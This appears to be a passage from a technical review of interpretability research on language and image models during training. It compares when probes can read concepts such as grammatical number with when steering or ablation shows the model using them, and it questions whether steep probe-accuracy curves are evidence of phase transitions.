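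On prompts such as "The octopi", followed by "have" or "has", Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50 per cent to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. These are roughly steps 64 and 2,000. The model seems to have learned irregular plurals by about step 512, and prompts with a distracting clause by step 2,000. The table gives the relative effects of some features in that comparison:

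| Feature responds to | Step 512 | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

At step 512, features for particular words and word pieces already influenced the verb. The more general feature for plural nouns had almost no effect then, but its share of the influence was largest by step 2,000. Accuracy on the harder prompts rose over the same interval, and the checkpoints are too far apart to show which change came first.

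A probe trained by He and colleagues could already decode grammatical number from Pythia-1B at step 512. Together, the two studies are consistent with number becoming readable first and a general plural feature starting to affect the verb later, as behaviour improves. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the probe was applied to the final layer and the crosscoder to the middle one, and the plural feature may not have existed at step 512.

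Bayazit and colleagues compared a feature's presence with its effect. They measured presence as the length of the feature's direction at one checkpoint divided by the sum of its lengths at two. They then removed the ten most important features one by one and checked how well this share predicted the relative damage. For the checkpoints at steps 64 and 512, the rank correlation was 0.94 for irregular plurals but only 0.32 for prompts in which a second noun follows the subject, as in "The granddaughters of every customer". In those harder prompts, a feature's presence was a poor predictor of how much the model relied on it, though the lower correlation is uncertain because each comparison used only about ten features. Relative effects estimated from gradients predicted the damage well for both kinds of prompt, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.93, respectively.

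Some features became important only after accuracy had levelled off. The preposition feature had almost all of its effect at the end of training, though the model was choosing the right verb over 90 per cent of the time by step 2,000. So even when one feature becomes important late, the model may have followed the rule earlier by using other features.

### Image generators: internal changes work before ordinary prompts do

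Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, compared different ways of getting the same behaviour. They trained small diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, to draw circles from numbers for colour and size. The training images showed large red, large blue and small red circles. The researchers tested whether the models could draw a small blue circle, using a separate image classifier to judge the results.

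An ordinary prompt gave the numbers for "small" and "blue" as they appeared in training. "Overprompting" gave a more extreme blue, such as (0.05, 0.05, 0.95) instead of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) for red, green and blue. In the third method, Park and colleagues changed the internal vector h that the model computes from the prompt:

h′ = h + α h_blue − β h_large

They tried four values each for α and β, which set how much "blue" to add and how much "large" to remove.

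Ordinary prompts worked almost every time after about 8,000 steps in some of the five training runs and failed in the others. The other two methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps. The model could therefore draw a small blue circle up to about 2,000 steps before an ordinary prompt produced one, and in some runs testing with ordinary prompts would have missed the ability.

The comparison somewhat favours overprompting, because Park and colleagues kept the best result from five colours. One was the ordinary blue, so overprompting could hardly score lower than an ordinary prompt. But taking the best of five would not produce near-perfect accuracy unless at least one colour worked reliably.

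Park and colleagues describe this as the difference between competence (having an ability) and performance (showing it in a given situation). A simpler account is that at 6,000 steps the model responded to "blue" in the right way but too weakly, so only a stronger signal made the circle blue. Pythia's early preference for "is" could hide a weak response to plural subjects in the same way. On either account, the point at which the model starts to follow a rule depends on how researchers elicit the behaviour.

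To find out what was still missing at 6,000 steps, the researchers replaced the part of the network that computes h with its version from the final checkpoint. In some runs, ordinary prompts then worked at about the earlier point in training, so the rest of the network must already have been able to draw the circle. In other runs, the replacement didn't help.

The gap was larger with photographs of celebrities. A model trained without pictures of women in hats never reliably produced one from ordinary prompts in two million steps, but changing its internal vector began to work at around 500,000 steps. A follow-up, *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024), reproduces much of the learning pattern in simple mathematical models, including a test error that falls, rises and falls again. It explains how such models learn new combinations, but not why one way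 of eliciting them works earlier than another.

For anger, She and colleagues found the reverse order, in which prompting worked before steering. A difference in method could explain this. Park and colleagues built their direction from the model's own response to "blue", so the rest of the network had trained on similar vectors. The direction that She and colleagues used came from variation in the hidden states, so later layers would not necessarily respond to it. Neither study shows when the concept became linearly readable inside the network.

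### A Pythia study in which readable features did not steer

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) measured what a probe could read, what the model's output showed and whether steering worked, all at the same checkpoints. It covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The four groups of tasks test contrasts in answer format, some with distracting or misleading cues.

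Xun scored both the probe and the output by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored at least 0.99 in every model from the first checkpoint, while the output improved slowly. To test steering, Xun added a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction and measured how much the correct answer's score changed relative to that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. The last column compares this change with the effect of random directions, in standard deviations.

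| Model | Output, step 1,000 | Output, step 8,000 | Output, step 32,000 | Output, step 143,000 | Steering effect, step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.71 | +0.97 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.97 | −0.56 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.90 | +0.45 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.91 | −0.56 |

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, steering performed within two standard deviations of a random direction. In four others, all at or before step 2,000, it made the correct answer less likely. It helped only once, in Pythia-12B at step 8,000. About two of the 48 results would fall outside that range by chance.

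Xun's title says that representations become readable before they become causal, but the results don't show when they become causal, because steering never began to work consistently. The results also don't fully show when they become readable, because the probe was already near its ceiling at step 1,000, the earliest checkpoint, and the study has no step-0 baseline. The data do support a long delay between readability and output in the larger models. The results for Xun's two preregistered hypotheses about onsets were indeterminate, and a replication on OLMo-2 counted as "weak" under rules set in advance.

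Xun also found that one public set of Pythia-2.8B checkpoints contained identical weights under different step labels, and used a correct copy instead. Anyone dating events in that model needs to check for this, because a curve over identical checkpoints will look flat even if the model changed during training.

### Whether failed steering means the concept is unused

A push may fail because of how it was done rather than because the model doesn't use the concept. Xun replies that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested and that the random directions had the same length. But pushes in the random directions barely affected the output either. Their typical effect on the answer's score ranged from 0.004 in the smallest model to 0.033 in the largest, and a change of 0.033 alters the odds between two answers by only about 3 per cent.

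The same push was also much larger, relative to the model's usual activity, at early checkpoints than at late ones. In Pythia-12B, the hidden state's typical component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at the first checkpoint to 2.16 at the last, so a vector of length 1 went from about 26 times the usual component to less than half of it. The early failures are therefore better evidence that the model wasn't using the direction, though such an unusually large push could also have disrupted the model. The later failures could be partly because the push was too small. By contrast, Ravulapalli and Chadha scaled their vectors to the hidden state's length when they repaired Pythia-1.4B's binding errors.

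A probe's direction can also work poorly for steering even when the model uses the concept. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is c + n, where c is the concept and n is unrelated noise, and the second is n/10. Later layers use only the first number. A probe can recover c exactly by subtracting ten times the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −10). A push of length 1 along the probe's direction changes the first number by only about 0.1, while a push of the same length along (1, 0) changes it by 1. The probe's direction has a weaker effect because most of the push changes the second number, which later layers don't use.

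Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, separate the reasons a push can fail. For a small push v, the change in the probability of words that express a concept is approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

J converts a change in the hidden state into changes in the output scores, and r is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first factor is small if later layers barely respond to v. The second factor is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's words. This factor is 0.5 when q is one half but only about 0.03 when q is one in a thousand, so even a good direction has little effect if the model is very unlikely to use those words. The third factor, the correlation, is negative if v favours the wrong words, which could produce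 early harmful effects like Xun's.

In four finished language models, a low value of the first factor reduced the effect by 84 per cent, and a low value of the second reduced it by 95 per cent. Shafran and Geva also restricted probes to directions that later layers respond to. This improved steering by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, and made the probes only 3 per cent worse at detecting the concept. They didn't test earlier checkpoints. But all three factors could change during training, so steering could start to work at some point even if whether the model uses the concept stays the same.

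The model's own readout can also help predict which directions will work for steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) applied the readout to intermediate hidden states and measured how well it separated concepts. Across five models, this measure correlated with steering strength at 0.86 to 0.91. Steering would therefore probably have been weak on the early agreement prompts, where the probe succeeded but the readout failed.

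Swapping activations avoids the problem of choosing a strength, because the replacement value is one that the model itself produces at that checkpoint. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) used pairs of sentences such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators". It took a hidden state from one sentence and replaced its component along a chosen direction with the corresponding component from the other sentence. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, swaps along a probe's direction typically multiplied the odds of the other sentence's continuation by about 39 across 29 grammatical tasks, while swaps along random directions had almost no effect. Probe directions in Pythia can therefore affect the output, at least for grammar in a trained model.

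Arora and colleagues trained some directions specifically to change the output. These had a far larger effect, multiplying the odds by about 46,000, but such training can also force a model to produce arbitrary answers. When the researchers subtracted each method's effect on a control task with arbitrary answers, the probe did better than the trained directions in Pythia-1B.

They also followed trained directions through Pythia-1B's checkpoints for two harder tasks, including learning where words like "any" can appear. The directions' effects emerged in distinct stages early in training. Applying the same swaps to the agreement prompts, along both a probe's direction and a trained one, would make it possible to compare when the feature becomes readable and when the model starts to use it on the same sentences. If swaps along both directions failed at step 512 while the probe succeeded, that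 would be much stronger evidence of a readable but unused feature than a failed push along the probe's direction alone.

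## What a sudden rise in readability says about phase transitions

A linear probe's accuracy can rise steeply over a small part of training, as it did on Pythia's agreement prompts. McGrath and colleagues liken the burst of learning in AlphaZero near step 32,000 to a phase transition. But a steep accuracy curve is weak evidence of one, because a network that changes steadily can produce the same curve. The best evidence comes from BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Researchers found abrupt changes in its structure and behaviour, then suppressed the structure during training.

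### Strict and loose definitions

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the large-scale behaviour of a system with many interacting parts. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of water, whose density changes suddenly at the boiling point. Temperature is the control parameter, which drives the change, and density is the order parameter, which distinguishes the two phases. Boiling is a first-order transition because the order parameter jumps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) explains that in a second-order transition, the order parameter grows continuously from zero once the control parameter passes a critical value.

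Strictly speaking, only an infinitely large system can have a phase transition. In a finite system, *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes, measurable quantities usually change smoothly. For example, let the order parameter be

m = 1 / (1 + e^(−Nx))

where N is the system's size and x is how far the control parameter is above its critical value. As x goes from −0.1 to 0.1, m rises from 0.27 to 0.73 if N is 10, and from almost 0 to almost 1 if N is 100. Each curve is smooth, but as N grows, the curves approach a jump at x = 0.

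Theorists have derived transitions of this kind for neural networks. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023), for instance, treats a high input dimension as equivalent to a large system. According to the review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), some of these theorists expect the transitions to be more gradual in practice.

Studies of training usually use "phase transition" more loosely. The training step takes the place of the control parameter, and researchers often examine networks of only one size, so they can't check whether the change sharpens as the network grows. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for any sudden change in a model's behaviour within a brief window of training.

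*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a standard between these two. Researchers should name an order parameter that separates the proposed regimes, connect it to the network's mechanism, and show that it changes more sharply as network width, data or computation increases. The order parameter is most convincing when it differs from the measure whose jump it is used to explain. In modular addition, for example, the strength of the five frequencies distinguishes the general algorithm from memorised answers without relying on test accuracy.

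### From a jump in accuracy to a change of regime

Anyone who infers a change of regime from a jump in a probe's accuracy is assuming four things:

1. Accuracy really rose within a short part of training, and the jump does not come from the plot's axis or the spacing of the checkpoints.
2. The hidden states changed abruptly too.
3. The hidden states changed little before and after the jump.
4. The change affected how the network works, beyond making one label easier to read.

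Each of these can be false without any difference in the accuracy curve.

### How steady change can look abrupt

Suppose a probe has to separate singular from plural subjects. The two classes are equally common, and their hidden states form two clouds with the same normal (Gaussian) spread in every direction. Let d be the distance between the centres of the clouds, in standard deviations. The best boundary lies halfway between the centres, so the probe is wrong only when a case strays more than d/2 standard deviations towards the other class. Its accuracy is therefore

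accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The next table assumes that d grows by exactly 1 every 1,000 steps.

| Training step | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Probe accuracy | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

On an ordinary axis, accuracy rises fastest at step 0 and gradually levels off. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling of the step takes up the same width, the same numbers form an S-shaped curve. It looks almost flat until step 250, is steepest at step 2,000 and is flat again after step 4,000. The logarithmic axis makes the rise look like a delayed jump at a particular step, although d grew at the same rate throughout. Plotting Pythia's early checkpoints at equal distances has the same effect, because the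 gaps between them keep doubling until step 512.

Accuracy can also follow an S-shaped curve on an ordinary axis. If d doubled every 1,000 steps instead, the seven accuracies in the table would be measured 1,000 steps apart. The distance would grow faster and faster, but it would follow the same rule throughout.

Sparse checkpoints can make even the most gradual of these curves look like a sudden jump. Even with d growing steadily, a researcher who saved checkpoints only at steps 0 and 4,000 would see accuracy rise from 50 to 98 per cent from one to the next. Behavioural tests can also exaggerate a change, as when they count only whole answers, as in Billa's study.

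### A sharp rise without a change in kind

Even a long delay followed by a sharp rise in test accuracy need not involve a new mechanism. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) produced this pattern, known as grokking, in a network that only multiplies its input by a list of weights. The correct answers come from a second, fixed list of weights, and training moves the network's weights towards it. The network has no hidden layer in which a new representation could form.

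Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε. The errors follow a normal distribution whose variance is the loss L, so

accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L))

Accuracy is the probability that an error lies between −√ε and √ε. When the loss is 64 times ε, accuracy is 10 per cent. Each time the loss falls to a quarter of its previous value, accuracy rises, first to 20 per cent, then to 38, 68 and 95. Late in training the loss falls roughly exponentially, so these steps take about equal amounts of time. Accuracy rises sharply as the loss passes ε, but Levi and colleagues write that "nothing particularly interesting is happening at this threshold", since the loss itself shows no abrupt change there.

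The delay arises because the test loss is larger than the training loss and reaches the threshold later. Late in training, the two are related by

test loss ≈ training loss / (1 − √λ)²

where λ is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. If λ is 0.9, the test loss is about 380 times the training loss. The network can then get nearly all its training cases right long before it does well on new ones, even though both losses are falling smoothly.

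The same network does change sharply when the amount of data varies. With at least as many examples as dimensions, the test loss eventually falls to zero. With fewer examples, it levels off at 1 − 1/λ, because the training data contain no information about some directions. This is much closer to a phase transition in the strict sense, but its control parameter is λ, so a plot of accuracy against training steps at a single λ would not show it.

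Levi and colleagues' formulas also fitted networks with one hidden layer well, including some nonlinear ones. Their result is a counterexample to a general inference, but it doesn't explain every case of grokking. The network that learned modular addition did build a new algorithm, which researchers established by examining its weights and activations rather than the shape of its accuracy curve.

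### What a saturated probe can hide

Once the classes are far apart, separating them further barely raises accuracy. In the Gaussian example, doubling d from 4 to 8 raises accuracy only from 97.7 to 99.997 per cent, a difference that is hard to detect on a test with a few hundred cases. The hidden states may therefore still be changing after the accuracy curve flattens near 100 per cent.

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tried to recover the missing information by adding random noise to the hidden states. The critical noise is the smallest noise level tested at which the probe's accuracy falls below 60 per cent. A representation is "fragile" if its critical noise is low.

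In the Gaussian example, noise with standard deviation σ increases the spread of each cloud from s to √(s² + σ²). This gives the following critical noise levels:

| Distance between centres | Spread of each class | Accuracy without noise | Critical noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 97.7 per cent | 7.8 |
| 8 | 1 | 99.997 per cent | 15.8 |
| 8 | 2 | 97.7 per cent | 15.7 |

Critical noise doubles between the first two rows, although accuracy hardly changes. But it also doubles in the last row, where the activations are twice as large and the classes overlap as much as before. The measure therefore needs to be adjusted for activation size.

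Reblitz-Richardson applied it to OLMo-2 1B at 37 checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart. The probe's task was to distinguish morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". The table gives averages over the model's 16 layers. The d values are rough conversions from accuracy using the Gaussian formula.

| Step | Accuracy | Implied d | Critical noise, unadjusted |
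|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6 per cent | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 73.1 per cent | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| 4,000 | 94.2 per cent | 3.1 | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 94.6 per cent | 3.2 | 18.4 |
| 20,000 | 94.8 per cent | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| 36,000 | 95.3 per cent | 3.3 | 4.7 |

Accuracy barely changed after step 4,000, while the unadjusted critical noise fell by about three quarters. Adjusting for the size of the activations removes most of this apparent hidden change, with the adjusted value going from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. By this adjusted measure, how well the hidden states separated the sentences also barely changed.

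The rise before the plateau is also less sudden than Reblitz-Richardson suggests. The study describes it as "step-like" at this spacing, going from chance to its plateau within one interval of 1,000 steps, but in the table the probe is still about 20 points below its plateau at step 1,000. The implied distance grew by 0.8 in the first 1,000 steps and by an average of 0.6 per 1,000 steps over the next 3,000. Real hidden states probably don't match the Gaussian assumptions exactly, but these numbers fit steady growth followed by levelling off better than a single jump.

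Reblitz-Richardson contrasts this rise with a more gradual one on sentences whose moral status depends on context, such as lying to protect a brother or to humiliate him. Accuracy on these sentences, averaged over four splits of the data, reached 70 per cent only at step 5,000 and levelled off at about 77 per cent. The fixed 70 per cent threshold exaggerates the delay, because it is less than a third of the way up the first curve but most of the way up the second. A classifier that used only the words in each sentence scored 86 per cent on the first set and 63 per cent on the second. The curves may therefore differ in shape because individual words are more informative in the first set, rather than because the model learns the two sets in different ways.

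Accuracy captured less of the later change in *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026). The paper studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for computer code, using probes for 164 elements of the Python language. One probe, for example, tested whether the word "for" began a loop or had another role, such as part of a comment. Median accuracy across the 164 elements was 65.3 per cent in the untrained model, 99.8 per cent at the first trained checkpoint, step 1,000, and 99.9 per cent at the end of training. The rise to 99.8 per cent happened between two neighbouring checkpoints, so we can't tell from the data whether it took ten steps or a thousand.

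Wilam also measured each neuron's response profile, meaning how strongly it responded to each element in its proper role, and repeated the measurement with a second set of prompts to estimate the noise. Between the first two trained checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, the typical profile changed 8.6 times as much as it differed between the two sets of prompts. By around step 20,000, it was still changing by 3.6 times that difference every 1,000 steps.

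Some of this later change affected the model's predictions. For 16 elements, Wilam switched off the neurons that responded most strongly at a given checkpoint and compared the increase in loss with that from switching off random neurons. The median extra loss was 0.06 nats at step 1,000, 0.25 around step 20,000 and 0.40 at the end of pretraining. The uncertainty intervals are wide, but the results suggest that the model came to rely more on its most responsive neurons long after the probe had reached its ceiling. Treating the probe's early jump as the moment when the model learned the concept would miss most of this development.

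### A broad change early in Pythia's training

Several measurements suggest that Pythia changes rapidly at around steps 256 to 512. Agreement probes by He and colleagues were near their ceiling by step 512, and Wang and colleagues' probe improved fastest around step 297. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, looked for a more general change in Pythia-1.4B by running 96 long documents through 19 checkpoints and following the hidden states from layer to layer.

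Researchers measured how far each document's average hidden state was from those of other documents, relative to the variation within the document. They also estimated how many directions that variation covered. In eight finished models from five families, both quantities settled within a small region in the later layers. In Pythia-1.4B, the share of later-layer states in this region jumped from almost zero at training step 256 to a large majority at step 512.

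A second measure, the inertia coefficient α, dropped to nearly zero over the same interval. It comes from fitting the equation

v_(t+1) = αv_t + F(x_t) + noise

where x_t is a document's position at layer t, given by the logarithms of the two quantities, v_t is the latest change in that position, and F is the part of the next change that depends only on position. When α is positive, a document tends to keep moving in the same direction. A third measure, how quickly the paths of different documents converge, rose above zero without a jump.

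Song and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition. Their measures don't depend on a probe for one particular rule, and two of them changed together, so this is better evidence of a general change than a single accuracy curve. But the share of states in a region depends on a threshold, so it would jump even if all the documents moved steadily towards the boundary and crossed it at about the same time. The inertia coefficient has no such threshold, but it could have fallen gradually between steps 256 and 512, because the data include no checkpoint between them. The untrained model's later-layer states also lay in the region, so Song and colleagues needed the other measures to tell the two regimes apart.

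If a general change of this kind made many features easier to read at once, a jump in the agreement probe would not be specific evidence about agreement. Researchers could check for such a change by fitting probes for unrelated features at the same checkpoints.

*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) reports a change point at step 256 in Pythia-410M, but the change is in how abruptly the probe's accuracy rises across the layers. At each checkpoint, Rahbar fitted an S-shaped curve to this rise and recorded its steepness, β. A high β means a feature becomes readable over only a few layers. The average β rose from 39.6 before step 256 to 66.0 afterwards, but this doesn't show that accuracy jumped between checkpoints.

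The rise in β is also hard to interpret. By Rahbar's formula, the middle 80 per cent of the rise in accuracy spans 4.39/β layers, or 0.11 of a layer before the change point and 0.07 after it. Probes at whole layers could not distinguish these widths. If depth in the formula is instead a fraction of the network, the widths are about 2.7 and 1.6 of Pythia-410M's 24 layers, a small but measurable difference.

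Rahbar found no change point in Pythia-1.4B. Its β reached about 291 between steps 256 and 1,000 and was near zero by step 4,000. Rahbar attributes the extreme early values mainly to curve-fitting problems. Two models trained on the same text produced different results, and the measure was unstable in one of them, so this is weak evidence for a transition in Pythia.

### Mazes: readability and performance rise together

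Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, compared probe results directly with behaviour. They trained small transformers to write out the shortest path through mazes given as lists of connected cells. They then used a set of linear probes to try to reconstruct every wall in the maze from the hidden state of a single token.

In a model trained on mazes with forks, the probes improved most during the periods when the model became much better at solving mazes. A smaller model, trained on mazes without forks, never developed a clear linear representation of the walls, but it still found exactly the right path in 38 per cent of new mazes of that kind. In a larger set of models, some performed well without a linearly readable representation of the maze, but the very best ones had one.

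The joint rise makes it more plausible that the probe's improvement reflects a change in how the better model solves mazes, but both improvements could also have a common cause. For example, a model that learned to interpret the list of connections might do better on both tests even if it did not use the representation that the probes decode to choose its path. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call their evidence for a causal role "suggestive but incomplete". They did not test whether altering the representation would change the path.

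### Grammatical structure in BERT

Chen and colleagues intervened during training. They first trained BERT three times from different random starting weights. Attention heads, the components that carry information between words, can specialise in grammatical relations. In "The bird builds ugly nests", for example, "nests" is the object of "builds" and "ugly" describes "nests". For each type of relation, they found the head that most often gave its strongest attention to the correct partner word. Their structure score was the overall share of partners that these heads identified correctly. The score comes directly from the attention weights, so it is not a linear probe of the hidden states.

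Their behavioural test used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often BERT preferred the grammatical one. They dated the onset of each curve f to the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The formula gives the date when the curve bends upwards most sharply over an interval Δ. It gives a date for any curve, however gentle, so the date itself is not evidence of an abrupt change.

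In all three runs, the structure score made nearly all of its rise in a brief window, and the grammar score began to rise sharply afterwards. Both changes accompanied a steep drop in the loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced the two scores with continuous measures, namely the amount of attention on the correct word and the relative probability of the grammatical sentence. They also remained when the researchers plotted the curves against the overall size of the weights instead of the training step. These checks largely rule out the artefacts that make steady change look abrupt.

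To test causation, they added a penalty to the loss for attention between grammatically related words in some runs and rewarded such attention in others. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps.

| Attention between related words | Loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74 per cent |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67 per cent |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74 per cent |
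| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75 per cent |

Neither onset clearly appeared when the structure was suppressed throughout training. The suppressed models still scored 17 points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, compared with 24 points for the ordinary models, so Chen and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion when they call the structure necessary for handling complex grammar. The penalty also made BERT worse at predicting words in general, which could account for some of the drop in grammar scores. A control that penalised attention between unrelated words at similar distances would help to separate this general harm from the effect of losing the structure.

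More structure did not come with better grammar either. Rewarding the structure left the grammar score unchanged, and Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the structure and grammar scores across 25 released training runs of BERT. The timing is stronger evidence of a link between the two, because grammatical ability still emerged after the structure when they used the penalty to shift the structure's onset.

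How long the suppression lasted also mattered. After brief suppression, the structure appeared sooner than usual and rose more sharply. If suppression continued, the loss had a different steep drop around step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to an alternative strategy. After that drop, lifting the penalty no longer produced the usual jump in structure. The network's later development therefore depended on which strategy it had learned first. This supports the idea of separate regimes much more strongly than a steep curve alone would. The experiments used only one model size, so they can't show whether the change sharpens with size, as it would in a strict phase transition.

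### What would count as strong evidence

A convincing test for a rule like subject-verb agreement would start with a continuous measure, such as the distance between singular and plural hidden states on held-out prompts, relative to their spread. Researchers could plot this distance beside the probe's accuracy. If accuracy jumped while the distance grew steadily, the jump would not be evidence of a phase transition. To see whether the network was also working differently, they could measure the mechanism, such as how much particular attention heads contribute to the choice of verb.

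The checkpoints need to be close together around the change. Retraining a small Pythia model and saving it every 10 steps from step 128 to step 1,000 would give nearly 90 checkpoints, compared with the four public ones in that range. Researchers could then test whether a curve whose slope changes suddenly fits the data better than a smooth one.

Several training runs would show whether the change is a regular feature of training or an accident of one set of starting weights. Researchers should plot each run separately, because averaging can hide a real jump. If five runs each go from 50 to 100 per cent in a single step, at steps 300, 350, 400, 450 and 500, their average rises 10 points at a time over 200 steps and looks gradual. Repeating the runs with larger networks would show whether the change becomes sharper with size.

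A useful test would also compare tasks on which the model improves abruptly with tasks on which it improves smoothly. If probe accuracy jumps just as sharply on both, a jump in readability is weak evidence of how the model's behaviour develops.

Finally, researchers would need to intervene, as Chen and colleagues did. They could use a penalty to delay the structure's formation by different amounts and check whether the change in behaviour is delayed to match. A penalty of the same strength on unrelated parts of the network should not delay the change.
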